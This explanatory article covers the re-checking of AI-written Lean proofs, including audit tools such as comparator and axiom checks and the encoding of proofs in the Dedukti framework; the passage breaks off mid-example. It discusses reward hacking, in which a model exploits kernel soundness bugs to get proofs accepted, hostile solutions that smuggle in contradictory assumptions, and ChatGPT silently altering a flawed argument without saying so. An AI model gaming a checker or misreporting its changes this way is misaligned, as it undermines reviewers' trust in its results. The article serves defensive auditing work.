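# Re-checking AI-written formal proofs and verified code in a shared logical framework

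## Proof assistants, kernels and the reason to check a proof twice

A proof assistant is a program for stating theorems and writing proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step of those proofs. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them when a proof is too long or too computational to referee by hand. The usual example is the four-colour theorem, which was proved in 1976 with a large computer calculation. Not everyone accepted the proof, and Gonthier and Werner removed much of the doubt in 2005 by formalising it in Rocq. Engineers use the same programs to prove that software meets its specification. In *A framework for defining computational higher-order logics*, Assaf (2015) cites CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, and the core of the seL4 operating system, which its developers verified in Isabelle.

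In 2026 language models began to write formal proofs longer than any that human teams had produced. Someone who trusts neither the model that wrote such a proof nor the proof assistant that accepted it can check it again with a different program, in a logical framework. A logical framework is a formal language in which one can define many other logics and check the proofs made in them. Dedukti is a logical framework whose developers built it for exchanging proofs between proof assistants.

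### Statements, proof terms and kernels

A formal statement is a sentence in the proof assistant's language, precise enough for a program to process. A proof is a separate object. Vaishnav (2026), in *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti*, gives about the smallest example there is, a Lean proof that any proposition P implies itself:

```
theorem tauto (P : Prop) : P → P := fun p => p
```

The theorem is named `tauto`, and `(P : Prop)` introduces an arbitrary proposition P. The statement, `P → P`, is between the last colon and `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which is a function that takes an input `p` and returns `p`.

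A function can be a proof because of a correspondence called propositions as types, or Curry–Howard. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers or lists. Lean also treats a proposition as a type, whose members are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If `f` has type `A → B` and `a` has type `A`, then applying `f` to `a` gives `f a`, which has type `B`. This is the ordinary rule that B follows from A and "A implies B". The function that takes a proof of P and returns it unchanged proves that P implies P. Statements beginning "for all" work the same way. A proof that every number n has some property is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n, so the type of the result depends on the input.

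Checking a proof now amounts to checking types. To check `tauto`, the program assumes that `p` has type `P`. The function returns `p`, so its type is `P → P`, which matches the statement, and the program accepts the proof. If someone offered the same function as a proof of `P → Q`, the program would again compute `P → P` and reject the proof because the types differ. The expression `fun p => p` is a proof term, a complete proof written as a data object that another program can check. The kernel is the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs and accepts or rejects them.

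Hardly anyone writes large proof terms by hand. Users write a script that calls tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. The tactics build the term, which may be enormous even when the script is short.

Comparing types can also require computation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, a kernel can compute the left side, get 4, and compare 4 with 4. Assaf contrasts this one-step proof with the longer one from the axioms of arithmetic, and notes that the proof of the four-colour theorem depended on such computation to stay at a manageable size. But the kernel then has to contain an evaluator. Lean's kernel also relies on a library for arithmetic on very large integers, and an error in that library could make two different numbers look equal.

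### Storing the proof, or protecting the theorem

Proof assistants differ in what they keep after checking a proof. Some store the low-level proof in full, a tradition that goes back to N. G. de Bruijn's Automath system of the late 1960s, which pioneered the idea of a single language for many logics. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, under which a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". The proof may run to many megabytes, but the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a short list of rules. Somebody who distrusts the proof can therefore write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic. Rocq and Lean both produce proof terms that allow this.

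Robin Milner arrived at the other design because his first system, Stanford LCF of 1972, ran out of memory. It stored every proof as a data structure, on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner decided that its successor at Edinburgh should carry out the steps of a proof but keep only the theorem, the way a lecturer with a small blackboard rubs out the early lines to make room for later ones.

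The system then has to prevent a program from simply declaring a theorem. Milner solved this by making "theorem" an abstract data type in a new programming language, ML. A program may store theorems, pass them around and take them apart, but the only operations that create one are the inference rules of the logic. For example, proving that P implies P takes two calls. The first applies the rule of assumption and returns the theorem "P, assuming P". The second discharges the assumption and returns "P implies P" with nothing assumed. ML's type checker rejects any program that would create a theorem another way. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from this design.

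The LCF design saves memory and lets users add proof procedures freely, but it produces no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that performed the steps. Paulson concedes this drawback but still prefers the design. Before a second program can check an LCF-style proof, someone has to make the kernel log its inferences. This has been done, and Assaf's translator from higher-order logic to Dedukti works from such logs, but Lean and Rocq users do not need this extra step.

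### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what people say it means. For a proof assistant of either design it contains:

- the statement, with every definition it uses, since a correct proof of the wrong sentence is worth little;
- the logic, since a logic that contains a contradiction proves everything;
- the kernel, which may implement the rules of the logic wrongly;
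- the compiler and runtime that turn the kernel's source code into a running program, including any library for big numbers;
- the hardware, memory included.

The code that reads in and displays formulas must also be trusted, at least by anyone who judges the statement by what appears on the screen. Paulson mentions that a dishonest contractor might tamper with this code to conceal a gap.

Of these parts, even the logic can be wrong, though logicians have usually studied it for decades. In the 1980s the HOL system had a rule that let users introduce a new constant c by an equation c = t. Gordon says the rule seemed obviously correct, but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that it was not. The expression t could mention a type that did not appear in the type of c, and one can write a t that is true for some choices of that type and false for others. A user could then prove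 both that c equals true and that c equals false. Even a kernel that implemented the rule perfectly would have accepted this contradiction. A side condition on the rule fixed the problem, and Andrew Pitts later gave informal proofs that HOL's rules for definitions could not introduce a contradiction.

Tactics and every other program that helps find a proof are outside the trusted base. *Extensibility and LCF* explains that users may write arbitrary programs to prove a fact, but only the primitive inference rules can create a theorem. A faulty tactic can therefore only waste time. Paulson runs six separate proof engines alongside Isabelle without having to trust any of them.

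By this reasoning, a language model is one more tactic. It may hallucinate, misstate the literature or misinterpret the problem, but the kernel will reject any step that does not follow. This is a good argument for asking AI systems for formal proofs, but it assumes that the trusted base will not accept an invalid proof, whatever the model sends it.

### What changes when an AI writes the proof

The most visible change is the size of the proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on Wiedijk's twenty-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The work took 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives the length as 13 million lines, more than five times that of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s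 Last Theorem in Lean*, reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Humans wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

Even checking the proof took an unusually powerful computer. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who had started a community project to formalise the same theorem, recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Fermat proof is no longer the largest. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, puts a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem at above 50 million lines and adds that people in the Lean community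 are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

AI-written proofs now cover more problems, as well as being longer. On October 6, 2026 OpenAI released 722 preprints on 372 mathematical problems, all from an internal model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though for around 38 of the theorems that code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A kernel catches this sort of error in a formalised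 argument, so the episode is evidence in favour of formal proof. Much now depends on the kernel, because few people will read 722 papers closely.

Reading a proof used to provide a second check on it. Paulson recommends legible proof scripts partly because they give a mathematician some assurance that does not depend on computers, and partly because they expose bad definitions. When a definition is wrong, the steps of the proof stop following the expected line. With 13 million lines of mostly machine-written Lean, people can't practically get that assurance from reading, except perhaps at the top of the proof.

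People and AI models also have different incentives when they write proofs. A person who managed to prove something absurd in Lean would normally stop and report a bug. If developers train or run a model until the checker accepts its proof, a proof that exploits an error in the kernel counts as a success like any other, so the model has no reason to stop. Researchers call this reward hacking. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a few lines that exploit such an error, anywhere among half a million lemmas, could be enough to get the final theorem accepted. In 2022 Paulson wrote that guarding a proof assistant against deliberate misconduct "smacks of paranoia". That was a fair view of human users, who mostly wanted their theorems to be true, but it is harder to defend for an automated search that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted.

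There are also bugs for such a search to find. De Moura writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the kernel. In August 2026 alone, Lean's developers published two postmortems on soundness bugs, which are errors that let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Lean has since begun to ship with four additional kernels. None of this makes the existing AI-written proofs suspect. Buzzard has no reason to think that OpenAI's Lean code would fail the tests he proposes, but he complains that in many cases nobody has run them.

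Anthropic had the Fermat proof rechecked with nanoda, a separately written Lean kernel, and comparator, a tool that also confirmed that the theorem's statement matches Mathlib's. The result therefore depends much less on the official kernel being correct. But nanoda implements the same logic from the same description, so running both kernels would not reveal a flaw in Lean's rules or a misreading that both programs share.

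### A common framework

A logical framework makes the two checks more independent. One describes the logic of Lean, Rocq or HOL Light as a set of declarations in the framework's own language, translates the proof term to match, and runs the framework's checker, which has no built-in rules specific to any of these systems. A framework also reduces the number of translators needed. Carrying proofs directly between n systems takes n(n − 1) translators, one from each system to every other. With the framework as a hub, each system needs one translator in and one out, or 2n in total. For three systems both counts are six, but for ten they are 90 and 20. Re-checking proofs without reusing them elsewhere takes only the n inward translators. Vaishnav also considers passing proofs along a chain of systems, but rejects it because each link adds overhead. The 2n count omits one step. Moving a proof from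 Lean to Rocq through Dedukti also requires converting it, inside Dedukti, from the description of one logic to that of the other, which is impossible without extra axioms where the logics differ too much. A re-check skips this conversion because the proof stays in the description of its original logic.

Vaishnav argues that if the framework accepts the translated proof, confidence increases in the result and in both checkers. If it rejects a proof that the original kernel accepted, there is a bug in the kernel, the framework's checker or the translation.

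In practice a re-check of this kind goes through five steps:

1. Fix the statement. Decide exactly which formal sentence the proof is supposed to establish, with its definitions and the axioms it may use.
2. Understand the checker: which rules Dedukti applies, and which equalities it settles by computation with no proof supplied.
3. Encode the source logic as a Dedukti theory, and find out whether that theory proves the same things as the original, or fewer, or more.
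4. Translate the statement and the proof term, and run the checker on the result.
5. Work out what acceptance shows, which means asking what has left the trusted base and what has entered it.

The encoding is the main new component that has to be trusted, because if it allows too much to be proved, false statements will be accepted however good the checker is. The translator has to be trusted mainly to preserve the statement being proved. Dedukti will normally reject a garbled proof, but it may accept a valid proof of a statement that was mistranslated.

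## Fixing the statement, definitions and axioms before re-checking

No checker can carry out the first step, fixing the statement. Lean's kernel or Dedukti can confirm that a proof establishes a particular sentence, but a person has to decide whether that sentence matches the paper's claim or the customer's requirement. For verified software, the statement also includes a model of the program, which may differ from the program that runs.

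A human auditor has much less to read than the size of the proof suggests. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) compares the sizes of the proofs and statements for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that need a human audit to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements used 218 definitions that OpenAI's code introduced for the purpose, and a reader would prefer ones that the Lean community had already examined. Four weeks after publication, people were still disputing what one of the ten formal statements meant.

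### Reading the statement

In a November 2026 post for Xena, Buzzard proposes four questions about a Lean proof: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Software can answer the second and third, and extra kernels help with the fourth. Answering the first requires a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

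Even one line can go wrong. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and amounts to this:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In Lean, ℕ means the natural numbers, including 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. Nobody can prove it, so a mistake of this kind mostly wastes the prover's time. A mistake that makes the statement easier than the real theorem is worse, because then a proof turns up and everything looks fine.

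The definitions usually take longer to read than the statement. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which does not yet define some of the objects involved. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof, in an AI-generated library, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

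This is a reasonable argument, but it rules out only some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. If a definition were too broad and included extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would be no evidence against the mistake. A reviewer with little time should look for definitions that are too broad.

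In roughly 38 cases in OpenAI's October release, the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were complete. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By Buzzard's account, the checking was still incomplete a month later.

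Claims can go beyond what the code proves even when nobody means to mislead. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind a website that a language model writes. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files prove. AI agents also did the reading, so the count is rough.

### Comparing a submitted proof with a trusted statement

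The official guide to this procedure, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For now this is a precaution. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

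The procedure starts with a file that the AI does not control, called a challenge. It contains the statement, with the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof would go. A challenge for Fermat's Last Theorem could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0)
    (hc : c > 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

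Someone other than the AI writes or reviews this file and everything it imports, which is less work if the file imports only Mathlib. Extracting a challenge afterwards is still worthwhile if the AI wrote the original statement. A contributor to Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, recommends this because it leaves a version of the theorem that is easy to inspect.

The AI supplies a second file, the solution, which contains the same theorem with a proof. A program called comparator judges the solution against the challenge. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program does the following:

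1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer, and exports the result.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. It checks that every definition behind the challenge's statement is identical in the solution.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list.
5. It replays the solution through the kernel.

The third step is needed because a Lean file can change what its own text means. A solution might redefine the symbol `^`, for example. Jason Rute, writing on Lean Zulip (2025), mentions the simpler trick of declaring inconsistent variables just before the theorem, which gives the theorem a hidden contradictory assumption. The displayed statement looks right, but comparator works on the underlying terms, where the extra assumption is visible.

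The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so a hostile solution could edit the challenge to make it easier. Comparator's guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine without protection.

Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true asks for a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and a proof that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. They expect the solver to define `ChallengeSolution` as "true" or "false", but the solver can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check, perhaps by a person, whenever a solution supplies a definition.

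A person also needs to review failed comparisons. In December 2025, a user on Lean Zulip listed AI solutions that compiled without placeholders but failed SafeVerify, an older tool of the same kind. Another contributor worried that correct proofs could fail over trivial differences in syntax or files.

### Axioms, placeholders and a clean replay

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three axioms are standard, and any other needs an explanation. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient.

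The same command finds `sorry` placeholders in imported files as well, which a text search of the main file would miss. Lean fills each unfinished proof with an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command lists this axiom even if the gap is several imports away.

An axiom with `_native` in its name means that compiled code did part of the calculation and the kernel accepted the answer without checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of this kind, made possible by a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. `#print axioms` listed four axioms for that proof: the three standard ones and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which puts Lean's compiler in the trusted base.

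A reviewer may allow an extra axiom, such as a published theorem that is too hard to formalise. Rute does not rule this out, but warns that every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". A new version of Lean can also change which axioms an unchanged proof depends on. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line proof that depended on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because the newer version filled in a routine step with a different library fact. Auditors should therefore record the version of Lean. They should also check the axioms of each theorem separately, because the newer command `lake check`, which rechecks a whole project, prints the axioms of everything it checked, including Lean's core library.

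While Lean builds a project, tactics and other user code run alongside the kernel and can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. Replaying the proof in a fresh process addresses this problem. `lean4checker` reads the compiled files and puts every declaration through the kernel again, but it assumes that those files are well formed, and an attacker could forge them. Comparator works from an exported copy instead of loading the compiled files. Its `--paranoid` option also runs several other kernels, in case one has a bug.

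*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records almost the whole procedure as applied to the AI-written proof of that theorem. All 175,187 modules compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one on replay. The five headline theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which guards against a tampered library changing the meaning of a statement. Another kernel, con-leche, used its own version of comparator's matching test to confirm that all five statements matched the challenge. Comparator itself was still running on the evening of 20 November. A sceptic can now concentrate on the five statements and the definitions they rely on.

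### A weakened Goldbach conjecture

None of these tools can help if the challenge itself is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis leaves out the case of 4, so the intended claim is that for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p and q with

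p + q = n.

The Lean statement keeps the range of n, the standard definition of a prime and ordinary addition. It changes only the final condition, to

(p + q) ∸ n = 0,

where ∸ is subtraction on natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so this subtraction stops at zero, and a ∸ b is the larger of a − b and 0. For example, 7 ∸ 5 = 2, but 5 ∸ 7 = 0. With ordinary subtraction, a difference of zero means that two numbers are equal. With truncated subtraction it only means that the first is no larger than the second, so the new condition says that p + q is at most n.

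The pair p = q = 3 now works for every n. Both numbers are odd primes, their sum is 6, and 6 ∸ n = 0 whenever n is at least 6. This holds whether n is even or odd.

Karazoupis ran this through Comparator Live under Lean 4.36.0, and all six kernel checks accepted it. This result was correct, because the statement is true and the proof uses no placeholders or extra axioms. At n = 20, however, the proof supplies 3 + 3 = 6, and 6 − 20 is 0 in truncated subtraction but −14 in ordinary subtraction. Karazoupis then used exact integer arithmetic to test the pair on all 999,998 even targets from 6 to 2,000,000. The pair adds up to the target only at 6, so the other 999,997 witnesses are false.

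Karazoupis made the mistake on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI systems make similar ones. A Lean expert would probably notice the subtraction in a one-line theorem, but could easily miss it in 5,600 lines of definitions. One quick way to test a statement is to try a few cases by hand, as Karazoupis did with the number 20. Another is to derive an easy consequence. The real conjecture implies that some pair of odd primes adds up to exactly 20, but the weakened one does not. If a reviewer had written the challenge independently, with p + q = n, comparator would have rejected the submission because the statements differ.

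### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

AI-written results often come as a paper together with a Lean file. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean file should not be treated as a check on the paper. A model translating a written proof into Lean typically keeps revising until Lean accepts the result. Lean tests whether the final proof establishes the theorem, but nothing tests whether that proof follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can get Lean to accept a proof only by departing from it.

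They show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean confirms the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

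Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. Lemma 8.6 of the paper is about an operator N, which takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The paper bounds the inverse of N by

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. To control m derivatives of the output, one therefore needs m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

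The two proofs use different Fourier series. Inverting N can multiply the coefficient at frequency k by a factor of order 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the output can multiply it by up to another |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, which leaves terms of order (1 + |k|)⁻³. Their sum is finite because, in two dimensions, any power below −2 is enough. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative and sums terms with power −4, so its estimate is weaker than the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the Lean version of a pressure bound, equation (10.19), includes an extra quantity and rests on a substantially different argument, so the two bounds are hard to compare.

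This does not cast doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is right. A weaker lemma is fine if it is enough for the rest of the Lean proof, and since F is smooth here, a fifth extra derivative is always available. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force among formalised theorems. Buzzard's first question covers whether that theorem is the one in the Millennium Prize problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying that the result establishes statements C and D of the official formulation.

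OpenAI promises only formalisations of "the results presented" in the paper, and any valid proof of a result will do for that. This defends OpenAI on the main theorem, but less well on the estimate in Lemma 8.6. That estimate is also a result in the paper, and the Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues cite does not establish it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. Their argument concerns methods that must work on every text, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart, as they did. If the Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would still have to check the translation and compare it with the original paper. *ProofFlow* (2025), a tool that uses a graph of how the steps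 depend on one another, is designed to keep the written and formal proofs closer from the start.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants from the paper. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof. Anyone who agrees will want the paper refereed, regardless of what Lean accepts. Someone who only needs the main theorem can rely on the Lean version, and a re-check in Dedukti would test that version. Someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere should either check the paper's proof of it or use the weaker Lean estimate.

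### Reading the statement again after translation

Dedukti checks the proof against the translated statement, so the reviewer has a second comparison to make, between the Lean statement and its translation. Take the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter:

```
theorem comm : ∀ (a b : ℕ), a + b = b + a
```

In Dedukti, with some details left out, it might become:

```
comm : Prf (all nat (a => all nat (b =>
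         eq nat (add a b) (add b a))))
```

Here `Prf` turns a proposition into the type of its proofs, and `a => ...` is a function of `a`. The reviewer has to confirm that `nat`, `add`, `eq` and `all` correspond to Lean's natural numbers, addition, equality and "for all", and that the variables are in the right places.

Suppose the translator has a bug in the way it names variables. Lean's kernel identifies these variables by position, so two of them can share a name without any confusion. A careless translator might then write both as `x`:

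```
comm : Prf (all nat (x => all nat (x =>
         eq nat (add x x) (add x x))))
```

Dedukti takes every `x` in the last line to be the inner variable, so the statement becomes x + x = x + x. The bug would change the proof to match. If the Lean proof applied a library theorem to a and b, the translated proof would apply it to x and x, which is a valid proof of the new statement. Dedukti would accept it, and the reviewer would have re-checked only a trivial statement.

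To keep this second reading short, the reviewer can translate the challenge alone, read the result, and then require the translated proof to have exactly that type. Or they can write the Dedukti statement by hand and have Dedukti check that the translated theorem matches it, which would expose the bug above. The reviewer also needs to compare the definitions of `nat` and `add` with Lean's.

The auditor should also repeat the axiom audit on the Dedukti file, because `#print axioms` does not cover it. A Dedukti file can declare a constant with a type but no definition, and such a constant is an axiom if its type is the type of proofs of some proposition. Every encoding uses undefined constants to state the rules of the source logic, but a translator could also leave one in place of a proof it failed to translate. The auditor should list all the undefined constants and rewrite rules (equations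 that Dedukti applies when it computes) and check that each comes from the encoding, a definition in the Lean source or an axiom on the permitted list.

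## How Dedukti checks a proof

The rewrite rules in a Dedukti file need as much scrutiny as its axioms. Dedukti accepts a proof when the proof's type equals the theorem, and it uses the rewrite rules to decide which types are equal, so one bad rule can make every statement provable. The rest of the checker is fairly simple. Dedukti's language, the λΠ-calculus modulo rewriting, has six typing rules, and only one of them uses rewriting.

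### LF, and what rewriting adds

The calculus extends LF, the Edinburgh Logical Framework, which Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin described in *A Framework for Defining Logics* (1993). LF is also called the λΠ-calculus, after its two main constructions. The term λx:A. t is the function that takes an x of type A and returns t. The type Πx:A. B is the type of functions that take an x of type A and return a result of type B, where B may depend on x. For example, if Vec n is the type of lists of length n, a function that takes a number n and returns a list of n zeros has type Πn:Nat. Vec n. When B does not depend on x, the type is written A → B. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, call the λΠ-calculus the simplest type system that combines ordinary types with types that depend on values.

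To describe a logic in LF, a user declares constants. Let Prop be the type of propositions, Prf a the type of proofs of a, and imp a b the proposition "a implies b". Reasoning with implication then takes two more constants:

```
intro : Πa:Prop. Πb:Prop. (Prf a → Prf b) → Prf (imp a b)
elim  : Πa:Prop. Πb:Prop. Prf (imp a b) → Prf a → Prf b
```

The constant `intro` turns a function from proofs of a to proofs of b into a proof that a implies b, and `elim` turns such a proof back into a function. A proof must include one of these constants, along with a and b, each time it proves or uses an implication.

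In 2007 Denis Cousineau and Gilles Dowek introduced the λΠ-calculus modulo in *Embedding Pure Type Systems in the lambda-Pi-calculus modulo*. It lets the user replace both constants with one rewrite rule:

```
Prf (imp a b) ↪ Prf a → Prf b
```

A proof of "a implies b" is now a function from proofs of a to proofs of b. Ronan Saillard's slides on the PhD thesis *Typechecking in the λΠ-Calculus Modulo* compare the versions with and without the rewrite rule. Both prove the same propositions, but proof terms are usually smaller and quicker to check with the rule. However, when comparing types, an LF checker only has to evaluate function applications, while Dedukti must also apply any rules the user has declared.

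### The typing rules

The judgment Γ ⊢ t : A means that t has type A, given the declarations in Γ. The letter s is either Type or Kind, and B[u/x] is B with u in place of x.

```
Type          Γ ⊢ Type : Kind
Variable      Γ ⊢ x : A                  if Γ contains x : A
Product       Γ ⊢ (Πx:A. B) : s          if Γ ⊢ A : Type

and Γ, x:A ⊢ B : s
Abstraction   Γ ⊢ (λx:A. t) : Πx:A. B    if Γ, x:A ⊢ t : B

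and Γ ⊢ (Πx:A. B) : s
Application   Γ ⊢ t u : B[u/x]           if Γ ⊢ t : Πx:A. B

and Γ ⊢ u : A
Conversion    Γ ⊢ t : B                  if Γ ⊢ t : A, Γ ⊢ B : s

and A ≡ B
```

Type is the type of ordinary types such as Nat and Prop. Type itself has type Kind, as do expressions such as Prop → Type. Before Dedukti adds a declaration x : A to Γ, it checks that A has type Type or Kind. The variable rule covers both declared constants and the variables of functions.

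In the product rule, x ranges over the members of a single type A, so "for every type" cannot be written directly in this calculus. But Prop is an ordinary type, so "for every proposition" can be written as Πa:Prop, which lets Dedukti express logics stronger than its own. The application rule allows the step from a general statement to a particular case.

Conversion changes a term's type without changing the term. In LF, A ≡ B means that β-reduction can turn both types into the same expression. β-reduction evaluates a function application by replacing (λx:A. t) u with t[u/x]. Dedukti also uses the user's rewrite rules to compare types. To apply a rule l ↪ r, it finds a subterm with the shape of l and replaces it with r, filling in the rule's variables with the terms that matched them. Two types are equal if a chain of β-reductions and rule applications, forwards or backwards, connects them.

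Proof terms do not record the rewriting steps, so Dedukti has to find them again. To compare two types, it rewrites both and looks for a common form. *Deduction modulo theory* (2015) points out that checking even a short proof may therefore take an arbitrary amount of computation.

### A complete check

Here is the theory of implication, followed by a Dedukti version of `tauto`, the earlier Lean theorem that every proposition implies itself:

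```
Prop : Type
Prf  : Prop → Type
imp  : Prop → Prop → Prop
Prf (imp a b) ↪ Prf a → Prf b

term:    λa:Prop. λp:Prf a. p
theorem: Πa:Prop. Prf (imp a a)
```

Dedukti checks the declarations first. It accepts Prop : Type because Type has type Kind, and it accepts the other two because Prop → Type has type Kind and Prop → Prop → Prop has type Type. In the rewrite rule, a and b must be propositions, and both sides then have type Type.

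For the proof itself, Dedukti works inwards from the outermost function, roughly as Saillard (2013) sets out in *Dedukti*:

1. It checks that the theorem is a proper type. If a has type Prop, so does imp a a. Prf (imp a a) then has type Type, and by the product rule so does the whole theorem.
2. The term starts with λa:Prop and the theorem with Πa:Prop, so the input types agree. Dedukti adds a : Prop to Γ. It still has to check λp:Prf a. p against Prf (imp a a).
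3. The term is a function, but Prf (imp a a) does not look like a function type. Dedukti applies the rewrite rule, with a in place of both variables, and gets Prf a → Prf a.
4. The input type Prf a agrees with the type given for p. Dedukti adds p : Prf a to Γ, and has to check the body, p, against Prf a.
5. By the variable rule, p has type Prf a. The types are the same, so Dedukti accepts the proof.

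In a Dedukti file the same development looks like this:

```
Prop : Type.
def Prf : Prop -> Type.
imp : Prop -> Prop -> Prop.
[a, b] Prf (imp a b) --> Prf a -> Prf b.
thm imp_refl : a : Prop -> Prf (imp a a)
  := a : Prop => p : Prf a => p.
```

Dedukti uses the arrow `->` for Π as well as for ordinary function types, `=>` for λ and `-->` for ↪. The keyword `def` marks a constant that may have rewrite rules, and `thm` introduces a theorem. A definition written with `def` and `:=` adds a rewrite rule from the name to the defined term, while one written with `thm` does not.

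### Proving 1 + 1 = 2 by computation

Two rules are enough for addition. Numbers start from 0, and s n is the number after n:

```
add 0 y     ↪ y
add (s x) y ↪ s (add x y)
```

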